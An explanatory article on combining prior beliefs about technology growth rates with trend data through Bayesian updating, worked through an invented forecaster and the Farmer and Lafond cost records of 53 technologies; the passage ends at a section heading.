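# Combining prior beliefs about technology growth rates with recent trend data

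## How a prior growth rate is combined with a fitted trend

Many technologies improve exponentially for years at a time, meaning that some quantity, such as the computation a dollar buys or the computation used to train an AI system, multiplies by roughly the same factor every year. Extending such a trend to a future date requires an estimate of the growth rate. Forecasters can usually base this estimate on both recent data and their prior beliefs, which may come from older data, similar technologies or an argument about what limits the technology. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for revising beliefs in light of evidence, combines the two into a single estimate with a stated uncertainty.

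Take a forecaster who believes that a quantity doubles every two years and then sees four years of data in which it doubled every year. At the old rate the quantity will reach a thousand times its present level in about 20 years; at the new rate, in about 10. The combined estimate falls somewhere between, and its exact place depends on how firmly the forecaster held the belief and how noisy the four years were. (The forecaster is invented, and all the numbers worked out for this case are illustrations.)

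### Growth rates and doubling times

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth is a curve that keeps steepening. On a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it is a straight line. The slope of that line is the growth rate g, the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of the quantity. The doubling time d follows from it:

d = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / g

Doubling every two years means g = 0.347, and doubling every year means g = 0.693. For a falling cost, the same arithmetic gives a halving time.

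Epidemiologists also use both growth rates and doubling times. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) computes an epidemic's growth rate as the difference between the logarithms of the case numbers at two successive times. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) converts growth rates into doubling times because they are more intuitive. However, the statistics are simpler for the growth rate, g, because a straight-line fit on a log scale estimates it directly.

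### The update, step by step

The prior is the probability distribution that the forecaster holds for g before using the new data. Suppose it is normal with mean m₀ = 0.347 and standard deviation s₀ = 0.10. About 95% of the probability then lies between 0.15 and 0.54, which corresponds to doubling times of 4.6 to 1.3 years.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed series under each possible growth rate. Forecasters usually summarise it with a fitted slope ĝ and its standard error se. *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (Murphy, 2007) shows why these two numbers are enough when the noise is normal and its variance is known. In that case, n observations with variance σ² carry the same information about their mean as one observation, equal to their average, with variance σ²/n. The forecaster's four years of data give ĝ = 0.693, and we assume se = 0.15.

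The posterior is the distribution for g after the two have been put together. By Bayes' rule its density is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood:

exp[−(g − m₀)² / 2s₀²] × exp[−(ĝ − g)² / 2se²]

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Expanding the squares and collecting the terms that contain g gives

−½ [ g² (1/s₀² + 1/se²) − 2g (m₀/s₀² + ĝ/se²) ] + constant

A normal distribution with mean m₁ and variance s₁² has the exponent −½ [ g²/s₁² − 2g m₁/s₁² ] + constant, so the posterior must be normal too. Matching the coefficients of g² and of g gives its two parameters:

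1/s₁² = 1/s₀² + 1/se²

m₁ = (m₀/s₀² + ĝ/se²) / (1/s₀² + 1/se²)

The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. The posterior precision is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the fitted slope, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the fitted slope, weighted by their precisions. The algebra behind this result is called "completing the square". The update is conjugate, meaning that the prior and posterior have the same mathematical form.

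The forecaster's prior has a precision of 1/0.10² = 100, and the data have a precision of 1/0.15² = 44.4. These add up to a posterior precision of 144.4, so the posterior standard deviation is 0.083. The data get 44.4/144.4, or 31%, of the weight. The posterior mean is 0.347 + 0.31 × (0.693 − 0.347) = 0.453, which is a doubling time of 1.53 years. The 95% interval for g is 0.29 to 0.62, corresponding to doubling times of 2.4 to 1.1 years.

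*Understanding and monitoring the evolution of the Covid-19 epidemic* (2020), a study of emergency calls in the Paris area, uses the same precision weights to pool growth rates fitted to several kinds of data series. A normal prior enters the calculation exactly as one more independent series would, so it should rest on evidence separate from the trend data. If the forecaster formed the belief partly by looking at the same four years, the formula counts those years twice.

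### What a prior is worth in years

The strength of a prior can be expressed as the number of years of data that would carry the same weight. Most people find this easier to understand than a standard deviation of 0.10 on a logarithmic growth rate.

The idea comes from statistics, where it is called effective sample size, and designers of clinical trials use it often. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition for normal data: if one observation has variance σ² and the prior has variance s₀², the prior is worth n₀ = σ²/s₀² observations. After n real observations, the posterior is worth n₀ + n observations, and the posterior mean weights the prior mean and the average of the data in the proportion n₀ to n.

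For a growth rate the natural observation is one year's growth. If each year's growth departs from the long-run average by an independent shock with standard deviation σ, then n years give a standard error of σ/√n, and the prior worth in years is

K = σ² / s₀²

A standard error of 0.15 after four years implies σ = 0.30, so the forecaster's prior carries as much weight as 0.09/0.01 = 9 years of data. The four years of data therefore get 4/(4 + 9) of the weight, which is the 31% found above. If the quantity kept doubling every year, the estimate would change as follows.

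| Years of data | Weight on the data | Posterior doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.82 |
| 4 | 31% | 1.53 |
| 9 | 50% | 1.33 |
| 20 | 69% | 1.18 |
| 50 | 85% | 1.08 |

Yearly growth rates add only one observation a year, so they outweigh a prior more slowly than data in the many fields where observations arrive by the hundred. The last rows may therefore surprise readers who expect the prior to lose its influence quickly.

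To set a premium, actuaries combine one customer's claims record with the average of all customers. Mahler's *A Graphical Illustration of Experience Rating Credibilities* gives the customer's record the weight N/(N + K), where N is the number of years on record. K is the average variance of a customer's claims from year to year, divided by the variance of the true claim rates across customers. In one example, half the customers have an expected 10 claims a year and half have 15. K is then 2 years, so one year of record gets a third of the weight and three years get 60%. In another, the groups have 5 and 20 expected claims a year. These customers differ so much that the overall average is a poor guide to any of them, so K drops to about 0.2 years and a single year of record gets 82%. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks that technologies differ widely in their growth rates should give a new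 series more weight.

K also depends on the noise, even though the belief itself does not. For example, *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* reports an expert prior, with a standard deviation of 1.70, for the effect of a drug against Crohn's disease. That prior would be worth 5 patients (4.2, rounded up) if σ in a future trial were 3.5, and 22 if σ were 8. Likewise, the forecaster's prior is worth nine years of data if yearly shocks are 0.30, but only two and a quarter if they are 0.15.

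It seems sensible to work out K while still choosing the prior. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* recommends showing experts how strong their stated opinions are in several ways, including as an equivalent number of observations. A forecaster who considered 0.10 an open-minded spread might widen it on learning that it gives the prior as much weight as nine years of data.

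When a prior is not normal, its effective sample size can vary widely with the definition used. Neuenschwander and colleagues find that a prior with heavier tails than the normal is equivalent to 33, 67 or 133 observations, depending on the method. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review of trial practice, therefore calls it essential to report the method.

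### How much a prior contains and how much it changes

K depends only on the prior and the noise, so the forecaster can compute it before seeing any data, which makes it well suited to planning. *What is your Prior Worth?* (Arena, Waldorp and Marsman, 2026) uses effective sample sizes in this way to find how large a study of a network of variables must be before its data carry more information than the prior. For the invented forecaster, the data first carry more information than the prior in the tenth year.

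*Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (Jones, Trangucci and Chen, 2021) points out that the usual measures of a prior's effective sample size ignore the observed data, although the prior's effect on the posterior mean grows without limit as the prior mean and the data move apart. In the forecaster's case, the prior lowers the estimate from the fitted 0.693 to 0.453, a shift of 0.24. If the four years of data had given a slope of 0.40, the same prior, still worth nine years of data, would have shifted the estimate by only 0.04.

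A prior can even leave a forecaster worse off than no prior. Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, measure a prior by how many extra observations someone with a vague baseline prior would need to reach the same expected accuracy. This number can be negative. For the forecaster here, the baseline is a flat prior, and accuracy is the expected squared distance between a draw from the posterior and the true rate. If the quantity really doubles every year, the prior is worth about minus 1.3 years of data, so the forecaster does no better than someone with a flat prior and 2.7 years of data. If it really doubles every two years, so the prior mean is exactly right, the prior is worth about 16 years rather than nine. The paper calls this second case "super-informative".

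These figures cannot settle how much to trust a prior, because nobody knows the true rate in advance. But a forecaster can check whether the gap between the prior and the data is larger than the stated uncertainties allow. Given the prior and the standard error, the fitted slope was expected to fall around 0.347 with a variance of s₀² + se², which is a standard deviation of 0.18. The observed gap of 0.347 is 1.9 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would occur about 5% of the time. This suggests a problem but isn't decisive. The cause could be a bad prior, a standard error that is too small, a real change in the trend or chance, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

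A related weakness of the conjugate update is that its posterior standard deviation depends only on s₀ and se. It is 0.083 whether the prior belief and the data agree perfectly or contradict each other. That is smaller than the standard deviation of either source alone, although most people would want to be less sure after a contradiction.

### When the noise is unknown too

Part of the remedy is to treat σ as uncertain, especially when it is estimated from only four data points. The usual choice is a normal-inverse-gamma prior, which covers both the growth rate and the noise variance. It gives the variance σ² an inverse-gamma distribution, a standard choice for a positive quantity. For any given σ², it gives the growth rate a normal distribution with variance σ²/κ₀. Here κ₀ is the number of years of data to which the prior on the growth rate is equivalent, and ν₀ similarly expresses the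 strength of the prior on the noise variance in years.

Murphy derives the update. Both counts increase by n, and the posterior mean is the same weighted average as before. The estimate of the noise now pools the prior guess, the scatter of the data around their own average, and an extra term:

κ₀n / (κ₀ + n) × (average of the data − prior mean)²

This last term makes the posterior wider when the prior and the data disagree. The resulting distribution for the growth rate is a Student t, which resembles a normal distribution with heavier tails. *Bayesian Analysis of the Normal Distribution*, a set of course notes, explains that the tails are heavier because the calculation averages normal distributions of many widths, and the wide ones make large deviations more likely.

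Suppose the forecaster guesses that σ is 0.30 and gives that guess the weight of four years of data, and the four observed years also have a scatter of 0.30. The posterior mean stays at 0.453, but the 95% interval widens from ±0.16 to ±0.22. The wider interval corresponds to doubling times of about 1.0 to 3.0 years. If the data had agreed with the prior growth rate, the interval would have been ±0.18.

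With so few years of data, even the way one represents having no prior affects the result. Murphy's reference prior leads to a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom (the parameter that sets how heavy the tails are), while the course notes let both counts of prior years go to zero, which gives n degrees of freedom. For the forecaster's four years of data alone, the interval extends 0.48 on either side of the slope with Murphy's prior and 0.36 with the course notes' approach.

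### Growth rate or doubling time as the scale of the prior

The normal distribution used for g so far is convenient, but it gives some probability to zero or negative growth, under which the quantity never doubles. *Understanding and monitoring the evolution of the Covid-19 epidemic* defines the doubling time as ln 2 divided by the growth rate if the rate is positive, and as infinite otherwise. Under this definition, any chance of zero or negative growth makes the expected doubling time infinite. This is true of the forecaster's posterior, even though it gives such growth a probability of only about one in 40 million.

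The average waiting time still diverges if the distribution is cut off at zero, because rates just above zero remain possible and the waiting time grows without limit as g approaches zero. Medians and other percentiles do not have this problem, since the median doubling time is 0.693 divided by the median growth rate. This is a good reason to report dates as medians and ranges.

The common alternative is a lognormal prior on d, meaning that the logarithm of d is normally distributed. This prior allows only positive doubling times and gives them a finite mean, which is about 2.1 years if the median is two years and the standard deviation is 0.29 on the log scale. Since ln g equals a constant minus ln d, a lognormal prior on d is also a lognormal prior on g, so the forecaster no longer has to choose which one to put the prior on. The drawback is that a lognormal prior rules out stagnation.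 A forecaster who thinks growth might really stop should assign that outcome its own probability and use the lognormal for the rest.

A prior that is symmetric in the doubling time d is not symmetric in the growth rate g. A doubling time of two years, give or take one, corresponds to growth rates from 0.231 to 0.693 per year around a centre of 0.347, so the range extends three times as far on the fast side as on the slow side. Flat priors also depend on the choice of scale, and Reimherr and colleagues warn that this choice can affect the result substantially. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the doubling time lies between one and four years. A flat prior on d gives a one-in-three chance that it is under two years, while a flat prior on g over the same range gives two in three. A flat prior on the logarithm of either d or g gives one in two.

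Published estimates differ in the same way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the parameter count of frontier AI models, the number of adjustable values in them, doubled every 8.9 months, with 95% limits of 7.2 and 11.6. The limits are unevenly spaced because the calculation fits a slope and then inverts the slope's limits. As growth rates, they lie about 0.22 on either side of 0.93 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes an interval that is symmetric on a log scale, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability (usually 50%), has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The limits are 107 and 161 days, each a factor of about 1.22 from the centre. The paper's forecast model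 draws this growth rate from a lognormal distribution with a matching spread.

If the invented forecaster replaces the normal prior on g with a lognormal one that has the same median and nearly the same spread near the centre, and keeps the same data, the median doubling time falls from 1.53 years to 1.43. The combination with a lognormal prior has no short formula, so the second figure comes from a numerical calculation. The median falls because yearly doubling is 3.5 standard deviations from the centre of the normal prior but only 2.4 from the centre of the lognormal, so the lognormal prior pulls the estimate away from the data less.

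When the published interval is symmetric on a log scale, as METR's is, the fitted slope can also be converted to a logarithm, its error treated as a percentage, and the conjugate formula applied on the log scale. Here the standard error is more than a fifth of the slope, which is too large for that conversion, and the method gives 1.28 years, far from the correct value.

### From doubling time to date

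A steady trend reaches a threshold after

years = log₂(threshold / present level) × d

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings still to go. A tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings, a thousandfold rise 10.0 and a millionfold rise 19.9. For the forecaster the waiting times, in years, are these:

| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | To 10 times | To 1,000 times | To 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
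| Prior alone | 2.00 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 39.9 |
| Normal prior on g, with data | 1.53 | 5.1 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Lognormal prior on d, with data | 1.43 | 4.8 | 14.3 | 28.5 |
| Data alone | 1.00 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

An error in the doubling time d shifts the forecast date by that error times the number of doublings left. The two posterior estimates of d differ by about five weeks, so their forecast dates differ by four months for the nearest threshold, one year for the middle one and almost two years for the farthest. The gap between forecasts from the prior alone and the data alone grows from 3 years for the nearest threshold to 20 for the farthest. A disagreement about priors may therefore hardly matter for a near milestone but dominate the forecast of a distant one made from the same data. If the estimate of the present level or the threshold is off by a factor of two, the date moves by one doubling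 time, however distant the threshold is.

AI forecasts use this arithmetic. One of the methods in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineers at the leading AI company do, but much faster and more cheaply. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower growth in computing power would affect the same trend. Its model makes the trend's growth rate proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the trend's. It finds longer delays for longer time horizons, because more doublings are needed to reach them.

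The same multiplication applies to the uncertainty about d, so the forecaster's 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.4 years, under the normal prior, becomes 11 to 24 years for the thousandfold threshold. That interval is too narrow because it treats future growth as smooth. If the yearly shocks are permanent, they add variance in proportion to the number of years ahead, while the variance due to the uncertain growth rate grows with the square of that number. The two are equal at a horizon of n + K years, here 4 + 9 = 13. Beyond that horizon, the growth rate contributes more of the uncertainty than future shocks do.

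## Cost records of 53 technologies: how many years of data a prior is worth

The invented forecaster's prior was worth nine years of data only because the yearly shocks had an assumed size of 0.30. Records of real costs show how large such shocks tend to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, examined such records for dozens of technologies, from transistors to milk, and tested how well a simple extrapolation would have forecast them. Their estimates of growth rates and yearly shocks are enough to work out what a given prior is worth for a real technology. (The study itself puts no priors on growth rates. The priors applied to its data below, and all results that depend on them, are illustrations.)

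### The data and the model

Most of the data come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, a collection of cost series from the published literature. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 yearly series of unit costs or prices. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost. These included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at a rate of 0.13 a year, and crude oil. Of the remaining 53 series, 39 are chemicals and metals. Only four are computer or electronic hardware: transistors, memory chips (DRAM), hard disks and laser diodes.

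Here, the growth rate g is the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. It ranges from about 0.01 for sodium and carbon black, whose costs halved every 50 years or so, to 0.84 for DNA sequencing, whose cost halved every ten months. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 yearly values.

Forecasters usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat each year's deviation from the line as temporary. This is a fixed trend with independent noise. Farmer and Lafond use a random walk with drift instead:

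log cost this year = log cost last year − g + shock

The shocks have a standard deviation σ, called the volatility in the paper. (The paper uses the symbol K for it, but K here already stands for the number of years of data a prior is worth.) Shocks in this model are permanent. If a new process makes a product 10% cheaper than the trend implied, next year's improvement starts from that lower cost. Under a fixed trend, the cost would return to the old line within a year.

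The natural estimate of g is the average of the last m yearly changes. When these changes are added up, all the intermediate costs cancel, so the estimate depends only on the first and last values:

ĝ = (first log cost − last log cost) / m

A forecast τ years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. Future shocks add up and contribute a variance of τσ². The estimated growth rate also has an error, with variance σ²/m, and τ years of extrapolation multiply that error by τ. Together they give

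variance of the forecast error = σ² (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. This matches the hypothetical forecaster's n + K years, because K is zero without a prior.

In practice σ is unknown too, and an estimate from a few changes is often too low or too high. When Farmer and Lafond measure squared errors in units of the estimated variance, their expected size is

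(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The extra factor is 2 with five yearly changes and 1.07 with 33. With five changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 units one year ahead, 20 units five years ahead and 200 units 20 years ahead.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting costs that were already on record. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated g and σ from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost in every later year on record and compared each forecast with the actual cost. The procedure allows 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 are for no more than 20 years ahead. Long series supply far more forecasts than short ones, and by the paper's counting rule, the 79-year series for milk in the United States accounts for 2,701, or a third of the total. However, the results looked much the same when every technology had equal weight.

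The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to positive autocorrelation, meaning that good years tend to follow good years. They extend the model so that a fraction θ of each year's shock recurs in the next year. The series are too short to give each technology its own θ, so they estimate one value for all of them. A weighted average of the individual estimates gives 0.25, while the value that best matches the size of the forecast errors is 0.63.

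The paper compared both values with the data by simulating thousands of artificial datasets with the same number and length of series. The observed distribution of errors was compatible with 0.63 but not with 0.25. However, 0.63 was chosen to fit the errors, so it may also compensate for other faults in the model, such as ignoring slow changes in growth rates. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the model is correctly specified.

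Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the data window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, about as much as they should if each technology's growth rate is constant. If rates changed often, old data would mislead, and a long record would be worth little more than a short one. Fewer than a third of the series are long enough to test longer windows. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast, but few technologies have enough data for such long forecasts.

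Other data on a technology might speed up learning about its growth rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested one candidate, cumulative production, on 51 technologies from nearly the same set. Their model assumes that cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles, and they gave it the true future production figures. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those from time alone. Cumulative production grows so smoothly that it carries almost the same information as the calendar. (Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this group's models.)

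### A prior's worth under two noise models

How many years of data a prior is worth depends on how quickly the variance of the fitted growth rate shrinks as the record gets longer, and this speed differs greatly between the two noise models.

Under the random walk that variance is σ²/n after n years, which leads to the formula already used for the invented forecaster:

K = σ² / s₀²

Under a fixed trend with independent noise, the variance of a fitted slope is σ² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the observation dates from their midpoint. For n yearly observations that sum is close to n³/12, so the variance of the slope is about 12σ²/n³. Setting this equal to the prior's variance, s₀², gives

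K = (12σ² / s₀²)^(1/3)

The cube appears because a longer record adds observations and also puts the early and late ones further apart, which makes the estimate of the line's slope much more precise. The distance helps less in the random walk, because random changes in the level accumulate between the early and late dates.

If shocks are permanent, the weight on the data after n years is n/(n + K), which reaches 90% at 9K years. If noise is independent, the weight is n³/(n³ + K³), which reaches 90% at about 2.1K years, since the cube root of 9 is about 2.1.

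For example, the cost of transistors fell at a rate of 0.50 a year, with a volatility of 0.24, over a 38-year record. Suppose a forecaster's prior for this rate was 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which means they expected the cost to halve about every two years. The table shows how many years of data this prior and one twice as wide are worth under each model, with the size of the noise set to 0.24 in both.

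| Prior standard deviation | Noise | Prior worth (years) | Years until data have 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Permanent shocks | 23 | 207 |
| 0.05 | Independent | 6.5 | 14 |
| 0.10 | Permanent shocks | 5.8 | 52 |
| 0.10 | Independent | 4.1 | 8.5 |

Under the random walk, the narrower prior still has 38% of the weight after the 38-year record. The posterior rate is 0.44, a halving time of 1.57 years, compared with 1.39 years from the data alone. Under independent noise, the prior has about half a percent of the weight, and the posterior is almost equal to the fitted slope.

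Doubling the prior's standard deviation divides the number of years of data it is worth by four under the random walk, but only by about 1.6 under independent noise. A forecaster who believes shocks are permanent should therefore choose the prior's width much more carefully. One reason to prefer the wider prior here is that the fitted transistor rate is 2.4 standard deviations from the rate expected under the narrow prior, but only 1.4 from the rate expected under the wider one.

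If deviations from a fixed trend line are independent from year to year, the comparison somewhat overstates the prior's worth. Farmer and Lafond measured the 0.24 from year-to-year changes, and each change would include the deviations of two years. A single year's deviation would have a standard deviation of only 0.17, and the narrow prior would be worth 5.2 years of data instead of 6.5.

### Evidence on which noise model is right

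In principle, we can tell the two models apart by what happens after a shock. If the trend is fixed, an unusually low cost one year is followed by an unusually large rise the next, as the cost returns to the trend line. In Farmer and Lafond's extended model, θ = −1 means that the following year cancels each shock completely, as with a fixed trend, and θ = 0 gives the pure random walk.

For most technologies, the estimates suggest that the trend is not fixed. Eight of the 53 series gave θ values of almost exactly 1 or −1, which the authors treat as a sign of estimation problems. Of the other 45, 35 have a positive θ, and the average is 0.27. The estimate for transistors is 0.19. Five of the eight excluded series, including phenol and Japanese beer, gave −1, so a fixed trend may describe a few technologies. But these series are so short that the estimates are weak evidence about any one technology.

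Lafond and colleagues examined the related question of whether costs return to a fixed relationship with cumulative production. Their checks generally favoured the model in which deviations accumulate, but they did not consider these checks rigorous because standard tests are unreliable on short series. Farmer and Lafond also report that the random walk forecasts better on average than a regression line, especially over short horizons.

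For costs, then, permanent shocks seem the safer assumption. Under that assumption, the fitted rate depends only on the first and last values, so only a longer record would improve the estimate of g much. Monthly figures for the same ten years would make the estimate of σ much more precise but would barely improve the estimate of g. The same is true of adding many products from the same years if they share those years' shocks.

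### Shocks that persist

Positive autocorrelation makes the wait longer still. When part of a shock recurs the following year, consecutive years are no longer separate pieces of evidence about the average. Lafond and colleagues show that, for long records and horizons, the variance of the forecast error rises by a factor of

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

When the record is long, the variance of the fitted growth rate rises by the same factor, and so does the number of years of data the prior is worth. At the pooled value of 0.63, the factor is 1.9, so the narrow transistor prior is worth 44 years of data instead of 23, and the wide one 11 years instead of 5.8. For the data to get 90% of the weight, the record would have to cover almost 400 years with the narrow prior and about 100 years with the wide one.

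With the lower pooled value, 0.25, the factor is 1.47 and the narrow prior is worth 34 years of data. The higher value reproduces the forecast errors, which is a reason to use it when the width of the forecast matters. But if some of the excess error comes from growth rates that change over time, the extra weight on the prior is justified only if the prior describes the present rate better than old data do.

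### Faster technologies are noisier

A forecaster may have to judge a prior before there is enough data to estimate σ. The 53 series help here, because volatility rises with the speed of improvement. Farmer and Lafond fit the line

σ = 0.02 + 0.76 g

with an R² of 0.87 and a standard error of 0.04 on the slope. They know of no prior reason to expect this. Technological investment might involve a trade-off between risk and return, or faster improvement might amplify fluctuations.

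The consequence for priors is simple if one states the prior's width as a percentage. Let the standard deviation be a fraction r of the rate, so that s₀ = r g. For a fast-improving technology the constant 0.02 hardly matters, and g cancels:

K ≈ (0.76 g)² / (r g)² = (0.76 / r)²

If we ignore the constant part of the volatility, a prior that specifies the rate to within 25% is worth roughly nine years of data, however fast the technology improves. A prior that specifies it to within 10% is worth 58 years, and one that specifies it to within 50% is worth just over two. If we include the constant, the 25% prior is worth about 10 years at a rate of 0.50 and about 21 years at 0.05, where the constant makes up a third of the volatility.

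Nine years is an average, and individual technologies vary. Given each technology's own rate and volatility, the 25% prior is worth about 4 years of data for transistors, 5 for hard disks, 10 for laser diodes, 11 for memory chips and 16 for DNA sequencing. DNA sequencing improves so much faster than the other technologies that it strongly influences the fitted line. A second fit in the paper, on logarithmic scales, gives it less influence and implies about 6 years at a rate of 0.50.

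These figures are all calculated assuming independent shocks. They would nearly double if the shocks had an autocorrelation of 0.63. They are based almost entirely on cost and price data. The study does not test whether the same link holds for other fast-growing quantities, such as the computation used to train AI systems.

### Using other technologies as the prior

The 53 growth rates can also supply the prior. A forecaster with a short record of one technology could ignore all the others, or could assume that the technology improves at the average rate of its group. A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. It treats each technology's true rate as a draw from a common distribution, estimates the mean and spread of that distribution, and uses the result as the prior for each technology. Each estimate then moves from the technology's own fitted rate towards the group mean, and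 moves further if its record is short or noisy. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Actuaries weight a customer's claims record in the same way.

Farmer and Lafond pool less than this. They estimate each technology's growth rate from its own data alone, and combine data across technologies only to estimate θ and check the distribution of errors. Other technologies' data therefore affect the width of a technology's forecast but not its centre.

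The four hardware series illustrate partial pooling. Their rates have a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Part of that spread is estimation error, because each rate comes from a limited record. The variance of the four rates is 0.0085 and their average squared standard error is 0.0045, which leaves a variance of 0.0040 for real differences between the technologies. The square root of that variance, 0.063, is s₀, and the weight on a technology's own record is s₀²/(s₀² + se²).

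| Technology | Yearly changes | Own rate | Standard error | Weight on own record | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 37 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 72% | 0.49 |
| Memory chips | 36 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 50% | 0.46 |
| Hard disks | 19 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 43% | 0.52 |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 36% | 0.43 |

Transistors hardly move, since their record is long and fairly steady. Laser diodes have only 12 yearly changes, and their halving time shortens from 1.9 years to 1.6. (The calculation is approximate. A full hierarchical model would weight the group mean by precision and carry the uncertainty about the spread into every estimate.)

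A new technology that is not in the group needs a wider prior than 0.063, because four series leave both the group mean and the spread quite uncertain. Using the uncorrected standard deviation of 0.09 is a rough way to allow for this.

A hypothetical chip technology has five years of data, a fitted rate of 0.25 and a volatility of 0.25, so the standard error of the rate is 0.25/√5, or 0.11. One forecaster bases the prior on the four hardware series, and another bases it on all 53 series, whose rates have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15.

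| Prior | Prior worth (years) | Posterior rate | Halving time (years) | Years to a thousandfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 28 |
| Four hardware series | 7.4 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 18 |
| All 53 series | 2.6 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 34 |

When cost halves, a dollar buys twice as much, so the first forecaster expects the chip's value for money to double every 1.8 years and the second every 3.5 years. They have the same five years of data and differ only in which technologies they regard as comparable. The estimate from the data alone falls between theirs. The 95% interval is much wider with the prior from all 53 technologies (1.8 to 29 years) than with the hardware prior (1.3 to 2.9 years).

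At the same volatility, the chip's own record would have 90% of the weight after 66 years of data with the hardware prior and after 24 years with the broad prior.

### Which technologies belong in the comparison

Partial pooling assumes that the technologies are exchangeable. Before seeing a technology's own data, the forecaster has no reason to expect it to improve faster or slower than the others in the group, so swapping the names on the series would not change any expectations.

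This is hard to believe of a chip and a group made up mainly of industrial chemicals. Even the 53 rates themselves fall into two clusters, with 48 at or below about 0.12 and the other five at or above 0.36. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.15 describes neither cluster well, and it gives rising costs about a 24% chance, although costs fell in all 53 series. A lognormal distribution fitted to the same rates rules out rising costs, but it puts even more weight on slow improvement, and the chip's median halving time lengthens from 3.5 years to about 5.5.

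The hardware group is more plausible, but four series are very few for estimating a spread. They may also amount to fewer than four independent cases, since transistors and memory chips share much of their manufacturing technology. The invented chip's fitted rate of 0.25 is lower than that of any of the four, which might be noise or might mean that the chip does not belong in the group.

The data are only weak evidence on this point. The fitted rate of 0.25 is almost twice as probable under the broad prior as under the hardware prior. That should make the first forecaster somewhat less confident, but it seems too little to outweigh the knowledge that the technology is a chip. A hierarchical model in which technologies vary within industries, and industries vary around an overall mean, could account for both the fitted rate and the technology's industry. With only four hardware series and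 one in genomics, however, the result would still depend heavily on the forecaster's assumption about the spread within an industry.

A forecaster could also predict the rate from features of the technology itself. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) cites improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technological domains, and describes methods that estimate a domain's rate from its patents. This estimate could be the centre of a prior, with the spread of the method's past errors setting the width. The forecaster would then need to assume only that those errors are exchangeable, which is a weaker assumption.

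A technology's era may also matter. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis supervised by Farmer, Lafond and Matthew Ives, studies the adoption of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Later technologies spread faster, with growth rates that rise roughly exponentially with the date of the first observation. If this trend is real, a prior based on old technologies would underestimate the growth rate of a new one. But the dataset includes only technologies that have reached at least 80% of their estimated final level, so it leaves out recent technologies that are spreading slowly, and that omission could produce the same pattern.

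### Technologies missing from the record

Selection also affects the cost data, and here it makes the prior too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond were interested in technologies that improve, so they reasonably dropped the 13 that did not clearly do so. But a forecaster does not yet know whether a new technology will keep improving, and dropping those 13 removes the failures from the comparison. It also removes technologies that improved erratically, such as Brazilian ethanol, which was dropped even though it became cheaper at a rate of about 0.05 a year.

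Restoring the 13 series lowers the mean rate modestly, from 0.11 to about 0.09, and raises the invented chip's halving time under the broad prior from 3.5 years to about 3.7. It matters more for the chance of stagnation, because 13 out of 66 suggests a starting probability of about 20% that costs do not fall at all. If the first forecaster gives stagnation that probability and uses the hardware prior for the rest, the probability of stagnation falls to about 8% after five years of data at a rate of 0.25. That is still too high for a 95% interval to exclude stagnation.

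Even 20% may be too low, since the 66 series are not a random sample either. Farmer and Lafond chose series mainly by availability. Lafond and colleagues note that the database comes from published studies of falling costs and does not represent technologies in general. Researchers have little reason to write such a study about a product that never became cheaper, and a product that disappeared after three years leaves almost no data. Nobody knows how large this second bias is, and it cannot be estimated from the data.

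### Evidence that shared priors help

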